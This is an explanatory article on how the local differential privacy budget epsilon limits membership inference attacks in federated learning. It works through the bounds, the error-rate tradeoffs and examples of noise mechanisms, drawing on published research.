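# How the local differential privacy budget epsilon affects membership inference in federated learning

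## What are federated learning, membership inference and local differential privacy?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client works out how the model should change to fit its own data and sends only that change to a central server, which averages the changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind the photos people take and the text they type on their phones. Google now trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple and Meta also run production systems, according to Daly, Eichner and colleagues in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024).

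The model updates that clients send depend on their data, so they can reveal information about it even though the data itself stays on the device. Membership inference is the attempt to decide whether a particular record was in a client's training data. Local differential privacy (LDP) is a defence in which each client adds random noise before anything leaves its device. The privacy budget ε (epsilon) sets the amount of noise, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

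### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round *i* the server holds a model with parameters θⁱ, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour, and sends it to *M* clients picked at random. Client *j* runs the model on a batch of its own records and computes the gradient G_j, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the model's error on that batch would change if the parameter changed. The client sends G_j back. The server averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step, with step size η, in the direction that lowers the error:

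$$\theta^{i+1} = \theta^{i} - \eta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} G_j$$

Then the next round begins. Federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, lets each client take many such steps before returning the resulting parameters. In their experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Either way, each client sends the server a long list of numbers that depend on its records.

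In a footnote, McMahan and colleagues give a simple example of how gradients can leak data. Suppose a model's inputs are counts of each word in the vocabulary. If the user never typed a word, its count is zero, and so is the gradient for the parameters attached to it. The non-zero gradients therefore reveal exactly which words the user entered. Gradients from dense networks, such as those for images, combine the contributions of many records and are harder to interpret, though McMahan and colleagues note that attacks are still possible.

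Membership inference attacks remain possible in federated learning partly because of how a very common kind of artificial neuron, the ReLU, works. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. If a record leaves the neuron at zero, the gradient of the neuron's weights for that record is also zero. Suppose that only one record in the world activates the neuron. The client's gradient is an average over its batch, so this neuron's gradient will be non-zero if the record is in the batch and zero if it is not. An update contains thousands or millions of numbers, which is more than enough to reveal the single bit of whether a record is a member. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) builds an attack on this behavior of the gradient.

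### Membership inference as a game

The fact that a person's record was used to train a model can itself be sensitive. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a clinic that trains a model on patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person had the disease.

To measure how well an attacker does, researchers borrow a device from cryptography and describe the attack as a game. Nguyen and colleagues' version from 2023 goes like this:

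1. Draw a batch of records for the client from some population of data.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, pick the target record at random from the batch. On tails, pick it from the population outside the batch.
3. Show the target to the attacker, who runs the server. The attacker sends the client a model.
4. The client computes the gradient on its batch and returns it. A client that uses LDP randomises its records first.
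5. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

A target is a member if it was in the batch and a non-member otherwise. The attacker knows the population, the value of ε and the mechanism, which is the randomised procedure that turns an input into a protected output. The attacker does not know the coin, the batch or the random draws.

In a passive attack, the server sends the unaltered model at step 3 and inspects what comes back. The literature calls such a server honest-but-curious, and *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker. In an active attack, the server alters the model before sending it, for instance by setting up one neuron, called the chosen neuron, to respond only to the target record.

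Playing the game many times gives the frequencies that experiments report. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of heads games in which the attacker rightly answers "member". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of tails games in which the attacker wrongly answers "member", and one minus the FPR is the true negative rate (TNR). The success rate is the average of the TPR and the TNR. The advantage rescales the success rate so that guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 1:

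$$\text{success rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}), \qquad \text{advantage} = 2 \times \text{success rate} - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

An attacker who always answers "member" has a TPR of 1, a TNR of 0 and a success rate of 0.5, so a high TPR can't be interpreted without the TNR.

"Adv" has different meanings in two related papers. In the 2023 paper, Nguyen and colleagues use it for the attack's success rate. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with two of the same authors, uses it for twice the success rate minus one. An attack with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 therefore has an "Adv" of 0.8 in the 2023 paper's notation and 0.6 in the 2025 paper's. An "Adv" of 0.5 means pure guessing in the 2023 paper but a 75% success rate in the 2025 paper.

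Both measures are averages, and Salem and colleagues warn that averages can hide the people most at risk. Suppose members and non-members are equally common, and an attack answers "member" for 1% of members and 0.01% of non-members. Its success rate is about 0.505, barely better than random guessing, but when it answers "member" it is right about 99% of the time. Some studies therefore also report the TPR at a very low FPR. Testing randomly chosen targets measures the risk to a typical record, and an unusual record can be much easier to detect.

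### What ε promises

A mechanism *M* satisfies ε-LDP if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* and every possible output *O*,

$$\Pr[M(x) = O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') = O]$$

The bound applies to every pair of inputs in either order, so no input, even an outlier, can make any output the server receives more than e^ε times as likely as another input would. This limits the success rate of any attacker. At ε = 0, the output is independent of the input, which gives perfect privacy but makes the output useless for training. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, so the guarantee weakens much faster than ε grows.

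The simplest LDP mechanism, randomised response, is older than the definition of LDP. S. L. Warner proposed it in 1965 as a way for survey researchers to ask embarrassing yes/no questions. In one common version, the respondent flips a fair coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips a second fair coin and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer "no", so the mechanism satisfies ε-LDP with e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

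A single answer proves little about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate the fraction *p* of the population whose truthful answer is "yes". The expected fraction of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, so if 40% of the answers are "yes", the estimate for *p* is 30%.

Biased coins give other values of ε. If the respondent reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite otherwise, the mechanism satisfies ε-LDP exactly. At ε = 1 the respondent answers truthfully 73% of the time, and at ε = 3 about 95%. At ε = 5 only about one answer in 150 is false, so little plausible deniability remains.

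### Computing on a protected record

Any computation that uses only a differentially private output keeps the same privacy guarantee, a property called post-processing. Let *f* be such a computation, and let *S* be any set of results. The result f(M(x)) falls in *S* exactly when M(x) falls in the set *T* of outputs that *f* maps into *S*. The definition of differential privacy already bounds how much the probability of *T* can vary with x, so f(M(x)) satisfies the same ε.

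In federated learning, if a client randomises a record and then computes a gradient from the randomised version, the gradient cannot reveal more about the record than the randomised version does, whatever weights the server has sent. Maliciously chosen weights can help an attacker make better use of what the randomised record reveals, but they cannot raise the leakage above the limit set by ε.

The argument holds only if everything that depends on the original record passes through the mechanism, a condition that is easy to break in practice. If the client trains on a randomised image with its true label, the guarantee does not cover the label. If the client randomises the same record afresh in each round, the server collects several noisy copies, and the privacy losses add up.

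### Local and central differential privacy

In central differential privacy, a trusted party collects the true data, or the true updates, and adds noise to the result before releasing it. In this model, the inequality compares two whole datasets that differ in one person's data. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the central model as the most common one in differential privacy research, but cautions that a system needs changes if it must withstand someone who might compromise the server. This caution applies to membership inference by the server.

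Differential privacy gives more accurate results when people trust a curator with their true answers. If 10,000 people answer a yes/no question at ε = ln 3, a trusted curator who counts the true answers and adds suitable noise to the total will typically be off by one or two people. If each person uses the two-coin procedure instead, the estimated total is typically off by almost 90. This local error grows with the square root of the number of people, while the central error stays the same.

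An ε from one privacy model is therefore a poor guide to protection in the other. Daly and colleagues report that Google has launched more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. These are central budgets, which hold only if the server honestly adds the noise. They limit what someone can learn from the finished model, but not what the server itself can learn.

Adding noise on the client does not always provide local differential privacy. In distributed differential privacy, which falls between the local and central models, each client adds a little noise to its update and a cryptographic protocol lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The total noise can be enough to protect the sum, but Daly and colleagues note that each client's share is typically too small for a meaningful local guarantee. The protection therefore depends on the protocol remaining secure.

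### Where a client can add the noise

A client can inject randomness at four points between its data and the server, and the choice decides what the guarantee covers.

- It can randomise the raw record. *Privacy-enhanced federated learning via asynchronous aggregation and local differential perturbation* (2026) applies randomised response to yes/no features, with the biased probabilities given above. All later computation on the randomised features inherits the protection. The ε in that formula belongs to one feature, though, and a record with many features can lose up to that much on each of them.
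- It can randomise the embedding, the list of numbers by which a pretrained network represents an image or a text. In the 2023 attack paper, a standard image network turns each picture into 512 numbers, and the noise goes onto those. The 2025 follow-up does the same with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches, and adds the noise to the patch embeddings before the layers that the attack exploits. This protects the image too, as long as the client sends nothing that it computed from the clean version.
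- It can randomise the gradient. The client trains on its true records, caps the size of each record's gradient so that no record can dominate, averages, and adds bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. The guarantee then concerns single records within the batch, which *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) calls sample-level protection.
- It can randomise the whole update, after any number of local training steps. In *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) each client adds its own noise to the update before returning it.

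For gradients and whole updates, what the guarantee protects depends on which two inputs the inequality compares. *PAC-DP* (2026) compares two batches that differ in one record. Its guarantee hides a record inside the uploaded message but explicitly does not cover whether the client took part in the round. If the inequality instead covers any two datasets that a client might hold, it hides the client's entire data, which takes far more noise. Gaussian noise also requires a second parameter, δ, a small term added to the right-hand side of the inequality, because the plain ratio bound fails for extreme outputs.

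The noise needed for a given ε differs just as much. When a record is randomised on its own, the noise must make it hard to distinguish from any other record. In a gradient averaged over a batch of 64, one record contributes only 1/64 of the average, so much less noise is enough to hide it.

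## What is the most an attacker can gain at a given epsilon?

ε limits how often an attacker can win the membership game, no matter how the client adds its noise. The ceiling is the highest success rate that a given ε allows any attacker, and its proof is short.

### From the inequality to the ceiling

Fix a target record, and suppose the client randomises each record in its batch separately with an ε-LDP mechanism. On heads, the batch holds the target and some other records. On tails, it holds the same number of records, with something else in the target's place. The other records follow the same distribution in both cases, so the attacker only has to tell whether one place in the batch held the target or a substitute. LDP limits how much that one record can change the probability of what the client sends. For every possible output *O*,

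$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[O \mid \text{member}]}{\Pr[O \mid \text{non-member}]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

Because the coin is fair, Bayes' rule makes this ratio equal to the odds that the target is a member, given that the attacker has seen *O*. At ε = 1 those odds can't go beyond 2.7 to 1 in either direction. The attacker's best move is to pick the likelier answer, and that answer is at most e^ε times as likely to be right as wrong. This is true for every output, so it is also true of the success rate *s* over many games:

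$$s \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-s) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad \text{advantage} = 2s-1 \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

The limit also holds when the server alters the model, because of post-processing. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) state the same limit for every active attacker.

| ε | Highest success rate | Highest advantage | Right answers per wrong answer, at most |
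|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 148 |

Randomised response reaches the ceiling exactly. The two-coin survey has ε = ln 3, which gives a ceiling of 0.75, and someone who assumes every answer is true is right 75% of the time. The LDP inequality alone therefore cannot give a lower ceiling. At ε = 7 the ceiling is 0.999, and *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls guarantees at that level "essentially vacuous".

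Solving the formula for ε gives the budget that belongs to a chosen ceiling:

$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Limiting every attacker to a 60% success rate requires an ε of at most 0.41, and limiting them to 90% requires an ε of at most 2.2. By the same formula, if an attack succeeds 90% of the time, the mechanism's true ε is at least 2.2, even if its designers state a lower value.

An attack's two error rates often imply a higher minimum ε than its success rate does. When δ is zero, the smallest ε consistent with an attack is the larger of ln(TPR/FPR) and ln(TNR/FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of members the attacker misses. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz et al., 2022) gives an example with 200 games, in which the attacker catches 65 of 100 members and wrongly flags 25 of 100 non-members. The success rate of 0.70 implies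 an ε of at least 0.85, while the ratio 65/25 implies at least 0.96. With so few games the estimate is rough, and the paper's 90% interval runs from 0.52 to 1.27. Even if an attack wins all of 2,000 games, we can conclude only that ε is at least about 6, because 2,000 games are too few to distinguish an error rate of zero from a very small one.

### Rare but confident attacks

The LDP inequality applies to any set of outputs, including the set on which the attacker answers "member". A member lands in that set with probability TPR and a non-member with probability FPR, so

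$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}$$

This matters for an attacker who would rather leave most records unlabeled than wrongly label one a member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, random guessing identifies 0.1% of members. No attack can identify more than 0.27% at ε = 1, 2% at ε = 3 or 14.8% at ε = 5.

The average success rate can hide attacks that identify a few members with high confidence. The attack that catches 14.8% of members at ε = 5 has a success rate of only 0.57, far below the ceiling of 0.993, yet more than 99% of its "member" answers are right when members and non-members are equally common. In the example from Salem and colleagues, a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.01% give a success rate of 0.505, which is possible at ε = 0.02, but the ratio of 100 between the two rates requires an ε of at least 4.6. For this reason, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) argue in *Gaussian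 Membership Inference Privacy* that a privacy guarantee should limit the TPR at every FPR, especially low ones, so that nobody can identify even a few individuals with certainty.

The success rate can also exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that a candidate is equally likely to be a member or not. In practice, members may be scarce among the records an attacker suspects. Whatever the prior odds of membership, seeing the output multiplies them by at most e^ε. *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses this to limit the attacker's precision, the share of "member" answers that are right. If 1% of the candidates are members, precision can't exceed 6.9% at ε = 2 or 60% at ε = 5. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers a less cautious attacker, with an FPR of 1%, when 1% of the candidates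 are members. That attacker's advantage can be as high as 0.98 while about half of the "member" answers are wrong.

### The region of possible error rates

A single plot can show both the ceiling and the low-FPR limit. It is a square with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the false negative rate on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Attackers who only guess fall on the diagonal from the top-left corner, where they never answer "member", to the bottom-right corner, where they always do. A perfect attacker would be at the bottom-left corner.

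Pure ε-LDP cuts off that bottom-left corner with two straight lines. One starts at the top left and falls e^ε units for each unit it moves right. The other starts at the bottom right and rises e^−ε units for each unit it moves left. They meet where the two error rates are equal, at 1/(1 + e^ε), and this point gives the ceiling on the success rate. At ε = 1, both error rates are 0.269, so the ceiling is 0.731. The first, steeper line sets the limit at low FPR. As ε grows, the lines move towards the sides of the square and the forbidden corner shrinks towards nothing.

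Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that a mechanism satisfies differential privacy exactly when no attacker can achieve a combination of false positive and false negative rates that the privacy budget rules out as too low. Randomising data on the user's own device can only worsen the attacker's trade-off between these two errors, as *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences* (2026) notes for tests on many observations.

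Gaussian noise requires a parameter δ, which moves both lines slightly towards the bottom left. An attacker who never mistakes a non-member for a member can then identify up to a share δ of the members. A mechanism that publishes the raw record with probability δ, and otherwise protects it perfectly, would satisfy the guarantee. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and a million records, it would publish the raw records of about ten people. The success ceiling barely changes, rising by about three millionths at ε = 1.

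Thudi and colleagues show that a nonzero δ lets an attacker's confidence exceed 73%, the limit under pure ε = 1. They train a one-parameter model for a single step with enough Gaussian noise for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If the target record is in the training data, it pushes the parameter down by 1, against noise with a standard deviation of about 4. The lower the final value, the surer the attacker can be that the target is a member, with confidence approaching 100%. But when the target is a member, only about one run in 20,000 produces a value low enough to raise confidence above 73%.

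### How the bound became tight

Researchers reached the formula for the highest advantage in stages. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) proved that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1. The proof first bounds the advantage by e^ε − 1 times one of the attacker's error rates, then replaces that error rate with 1, its largest possible value. Because no advantage can exceed 1, the bound excludes nothing when ε is above ln 2, or about 0.69. At ε = 1, for example, the bound is 1.72.

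Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, started instead from the limit on the TPR at a given FPR. With δ = 0, this gives an advantage of at most 1 − e^−ε, which is 0.632 at ε = 1. It never reaches 1, but it uses only one of the two lines in the picture. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, added the two inequalities together:

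$$(\text{FNR} + \text{FPR})(1 + e^{\varepsilon}) \ge 2(1-\delta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{advantage} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

Three successively tighter upper bounds on an attacker's membership advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) are e^ε − 1, 1 − e^−ε and (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, the tightest bound is 0.462. If members and non-members are equally likely, the first formula puts no limit on the attacker's success rate at ε = 1, the second limits it to 0.816, and the third to 0.731. For small budgets, the third formula roughly halves the bound on advantage. At ε = 0.1, the three formulas give 0.105, 0.095 and 0.050. Thudi and colleagues later derived the tightest bound in a different way and pointed out that any improvement would need information beyond the differential privacy guarantee itself, such as how loose the guarantee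 is on particular datasets.

### When an attacker can exceed the ceiling

The ε in the formula has to cover everything the client releases about the record: its label, all its features and every repeated release. Kairouz and colleagues note that, without extra δ, no general bound on the total is tighter than the sum of the separate budgets. Five fresh randomisations of a record at ε = 1 therefore count as ε = 5, which raises the ceiling from 0.731 to 0.993.

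The proof assumed that the rest of the batch looks the same whether or not the target is in it. This fails if a client's records resemble one another, because the target's presence then makes similar records more likely, and each of those records adds its own noisy evidence of the target's presence. Humphries and colleagues give the extreme case of a training set of *n* identical records. The client's whole dataset changes with the target, so the ratio of probabilities can reach e^(nε) instead of e^ε. By the same reasoning, ten near-identical photos, each randomised at ε = 0.5, can leak as much about the person in them as a single photo at ε = 5.

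Humphries and colleagues tested how dependence between records affects membership inference on small neural networks trained with central differential privacy. They used existing attacks that had no information about the relations between records. In one experiment, a clustering algorithm split census records into two groups, and the members came from one group and the non-members from the other. At ε of 1 and above, the attacks came close to a perfect advantage, well above the bound. Another experiment skewed the share of men and women in the training data. An attack on a model trained only on women's records at ε = 0.01 did about as well as an attack on a model trained on balanced data without differential privacy.

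Such extreme splits are artificial, but some natural ones also helped the attacker. The attacks did much better than on shuffled records when the members were heart patients from one hospital and the non-members were heart patients from three others. The increase was smaller when the members came from one Texas health region. The attacker could also exploit differences in how two research groups had prepared datasets from the same US census.

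These results do not show that differential privacy is broken, as Humphries and colleagues stress. The attacks partly detect the kind of data the model saw, such as which hospital supplied it, and a guarantee for single records does not cover that. Erlingsson and colleagues illustrate this with training images whose first pixel is always 0 and test images whose first pixel is always 1. An attack could separate the two sets even if the model protected every record well.

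The problem still matters in federated learning, where each client may hold one owner's photos or one hospital's patient records. Humphries and colleagues did not test LDP, but their argument also applies to it, because LDP applied to single records gives the server a separate noisy report on each related record. An ε that covers the client's entire data would restore the limit on the attacker's gain.

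### Why real attacks may fall short of the ceiling

The upper bound on an attacker's success covers the worst pair of records and the best possible attacker, so real attacks can be much weaker. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a classifier on shopping records with a central ε of 10. At an FPR of 5%, their attack identified 7.8% of members, while the upper bound was practically 100%. An ε of about 0.45 would lower the bound to 7.8%.

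Lowy and colleagues attribute such gaps to two assumptions in the definition of central differential privacy. The attacker is assumed to know every other record in the dataset, and the guarantee must hold for every possible dataset, including the hardest to protect. They analysed an attacker who knows only that the training set is a random half of some larger collection. For one standard mechanism and certain collections, a stated ε of 7.5 limited this attacker to a success rate of 52.5%, the same limit that ε = 0.1 would give. In their simulations, protection was weaker when the data were more spread out, because such data are more likely to contain outliers that an attacker can recognise.

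Much of this protection is lost in federated learning with LDP. Lowy and colleagues show that when the dataset is a single record, their relaxed notion of privacy is equivalent to ordinary differential privacy. The attacker has no other records to be uncertain about, so a record that the client randomises and sends on its own gets no extra protection. A gradient averaged over a batch does mix in other records, but an active server can set up a neuron that most of them don't activate.

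Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues attribute the gap in central training to the theory's assumption of a strong attacker, who can see and tamper with the gradients at every step. A federated server has this power, unlike someone who can only query the finished model. In the 2025 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that set weights directly came close to a 100% success rate as ε approached 6, where the ceiling is 99.8%.

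## Why do member and non-member values overlap when epsilon is small?

Suppose the server's evidence about a target record is a single number, such as the value of one neuron. The client's noise makes this number vary between runs of the membership game. Over many runs, the number follows one distribution when the target is a member and another when it is not. The overlap is the area that lies under both distribution curves. It determines how well the best possible attacker can do, and ε limits how small it can be.

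### From overlap to success rate

Let p₁(x) be the height of the member curve at x and p₀(x) the height of the non-member curve. The best attacker answers "member" wherever p₁ is higher and "non-member" everywhere else. This attacker errs only when the value came from the lower of the two curves at that point. With a fair coin, the error rate is therefore half the area under the lower curve:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(p_0(x),\,p_1(x)\big)\,dx, \qquad \text{best success rate} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{overlap}, \qquad \text{best advantage} = 1 - \text{overlap}$$

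The attacker's success rate is 0.5 when the two curves are identical (an overlap of 1), and it is 1 when they share no area. The formulas also hold for an attacker who sees many numbers at once, if p₀ and p₁ are the joint distributions of those numbers.

*Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin et al., 2020) uses the overlap as a measure of security. It proves that a mechanism is least secure when the attacker must choose between two equally likely inputs whose output distributions are as far apart as possible, so it is enough to study pairs of records. The non-members in the membership game are many different records, but the average of their curves can't be further from the member curve than the most distant individual curve is.

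The ceiling on the success rate also limits how small the overlap can get. Because the best success rate is one minus half the overlap, every ε-LDP mechanism must satisfy

$$\text{overlap} \ge \frac{2}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The minimum overlap is 0.95 at ε = 0.1, 0.54 at ε = 1, 0.095 at ε = 3 and 0.013 at ε = 5. The member and non-member curves must therefore overlap under every ε-LDP mechanism when ε is small. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues show that, for any number of possible inputs and outputs, some ε-LDP mechanism has exactly the minimum overlap. At large ε the curves can separate, but whether they do depends on the mechanism and the data.

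### One neuron value with Laplace noise

The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The noise scale is the largest possible difference between two inputs, divided by ε. Suppose a client limits a neuron's value to the range from −1 to +1, so the scale is 2/ε. Before the client adds noise, the value is +1 for the member and −1 for the non-member.

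By symmetry, the best attacker answers "member" when the noisy value is above zero. A non-member's value is above zero only if the noise exceeds +1, which happens with probability ½e^(−ε/2). A member's value falls below zero with the same probability. The best success rate is therefore 1 − ½e^(−ε/2) and the overlap is e^(−ε/2), which is consistent with the general result for Laplace noise derived in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (Ghazi and Issa, 2023).

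| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Overlap | Best success rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 0.951 | 0.524 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.607 | 0.697 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.223 | 0.888 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.082 | 0.959 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.007 | 0.997 | above 0.9999 |

The two curves peak at −1 and +1 for every ε, and only their widths change. At ε = 0.1 the noise is 14 times as large as the distance between the peaks, so the curves are low and wide and overlap almost entirely. Each curve still has 61% of its peak height at the midpoint when ε = 1, and 22% when ε = 3. At ε = 10 the curves are narrow and fall almost to zero between the peaks.

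The success rate stays below the ceiling because values between the peaks are weak evidence. A noisy value x between −1 and +1 gives odds of e^(εx) to 1 that the target is a member, and the odds reach e^ε only at +1 and beyond. At ε = 5 both success rates are above 95%, but the best attacker is wrong 4.1% of the time under Laplace noise, compared with 0.7% at the ceiling. Ghazi and Issa show that the staircase mechanism, which adds noise with a stepped density, can reach the ceiling exactly, because every value then gives the full odds of e^ε.

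Laplace noise gives no protection beyond the LDP guarantee against an attacker who answers "member" only when confident. An attacker who gives that answer only for values above +1 correctly flags half of the members and wrongly flags ½e^−ε of the non-members, which is 2.5% at ε = 3. The ratio of the two rates is e^ε, the highest that LDP allows.

The two records in the example are at opposite ends of the range, but most pairs lie closer together. If the clean values are −0.2 and +0.2 and the noise is the same, the overlap is e^(−ε/10), so ε = 5 protects this pair as well as ε = 1 protects the extreme pair. An active server can therefore reduce the overlap by choosing weights that push the values of the target and the other records towards opposite ends.

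### One value out of 1,024

Some mechanisms replace a value with another value from a fixed list. In k-ary randomised response, which *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) describes as a multiple-choice version of Warner's survey method, the client holds one of *k* possible values and reports

$$\Pr[\text{report } y \mid \text{true value } x] = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1} & \text{if } y = x,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1} & \text{for each other value } y.\end{cases}$$

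The ratio of the two probabilities is e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies ε-LDP for every *k*. The overlap, however, depends strongly on *k*. For an attacker deciding between two possible true values,

$$\text{best success rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}$$

With *k* = 2, this is the highest possible success rate. With *k* = 1,024, for example if the client sorts its images into 1,024 categories and reports only the category, the highest success rate is 0.51 at ε = 3, 0.56 at ε = 5 and 0.87 at ε = 8. The client reports the true value only 1.9% of the time at ε = 3, 12.7% at ε = 5 and 74% at ε = 8. Most of the other reports match neither of the attacker's two candidates. Such a report is equally likely whichever candidate is true, so it doesn't help the attacker choose between them.

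The same ε therefore protects the average record better when the domain is large, but it doesn't better protect records whose reports match the target. If members and non-members are equally common, the odds of membership after a match are still e^ε to 1. At ε = 3, an attacker who answers "member" only after a match identifies just 1.9% of members, but 95% of those answers are right.

A matching report also reveals more when the value is rare. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) finds this by calculating the leakage for each possible report. At ε = 3 with 1,024 values, a report of a value that almost nobody has makes that value about 20 times as likely to be the true one as it was before the report. If half of the population has the value, the report makes it only 1.9 times as likely.

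In federated learning, the other records in the batch can also cause false alarms, because randomisation may change one of them to the target's value. Nguyen and colleagues account for this in a lower bound on the success rate of a server that sets a neuron to respond only to the target. For a batch of 64 and 1,024 possible values, the bound is 0.54 at ε = 5 and 0.86 at ε = 8. Mixing the record into a batch of this size therefore adds little protection when there are so many possible values.

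A large domain stops helping if the client reduces the value to a single bit before randomising it. If the client reports only whether its category is in the first or second half of the list, and the two candidates are in different halves, the success rate at ε = 3 rises from 0.51 back to 0.953. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) proves that such two-output mechanisms also preserve the most information for legitimate statistics when ε is small, while k-ary randomised response does so when ε is large.

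The bit itself may be only partial evidence of membership. *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints* (2023) shows that binary randomised response multiplies the attacker's advantage from such a bit by exactly (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). If the true bit is 1 for 90% of members and 30% of non-members, an attacker who sees it has an advantage of 0.6. At ε = 1, randomising the bit reduces that advantage to 0.28.

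### Many weak features add up

A record usually contains many numbers. Suppose a client represents each image by 512 features, keeps only the sign of each, and randomises every sign with binary randomised response. If the whole record has a budget of ε, each sign can get ε/512. *Causal Discovery Under Local Privacy* (2023) describes this equal split and another that gives larger shares to attributes with more possible values.

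At ε = 8, each sign has a budget of 0.016, and the client reports it correctly 50.4% of the time. The member and non-member distributions of one reported sign overlap by 99.2%, so an attacker who looks at a single feature scores at most 0.504.

The attacker can instead count how many of the 512 reported signs match the target's. The expected number of matches is 258 for a member and 254 for a record with the opposite sign on every feature. The standard deviation is about 11, so the two distributions still overlap heavily, but the best success rate rises to 0.57. A neuron can do this counting if the server sets the neuron's weights to the target's signs.

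Ghazi and Issa describe the general pattern. When many small budgets add up, the attacker's problem approaches that of telling apart two bell curves of equal width. With an equal split over *d* features, the peaks are ε/√d standard deviations apart, so

$$\text{best success rate} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The square root appears because the evidence in a noisy report shrinks with the square of its budget. Kairouz and colleagues show that, in a test between two hypotheses at small ε, *n* noisy reports are worth about ε²n clean ones. Splitting a budget over *d* features therefore leaves d × (ε/d)² = ε²/d of evidence in total.

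This success rate is far below the ceiling of 0.9997 at ε = 8. The odds reach e⁸ only if all 512 reported signs agree with the target, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵² even for a member. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) formalises this argument. Except on rare outputs, *k* randomised responses with a budget of ε each behave like a single mechanism whose budget grows with ε√k, up to a logarithmic factor, rather than with kε.

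Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove a more cautious bound for any mechanism, in which the overlaps of separate outputs multiply in the worst case. For the 512 signs at ε = 8, the bound allows an overlap as small as 0.018 and a success rate as high as 0.99, which is much too pessimistic here. The bound is exact in other cases, particularly when an output is rare but decisive. In an example from their paper, two pairs of inputs both have an overlap of 0.6 after one output. After two outputs, the overlap is 0.44 for the first pair and 0.36, which is 0.6 squared, for the second. In the second pair, one input sometimes produces an output that the other never does.

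Pooling the reports is much more dangerous if the client doesn't split the budget among the signs. With ε = 0.1 for each of 512 signs, each report on its own is close to a coin flip, but an attacker who pools them can tell the record from the opposite one with a success rate of 0.87. The budget for the whole record is then 512 × 0.1 ≈ 51, not 0.1.

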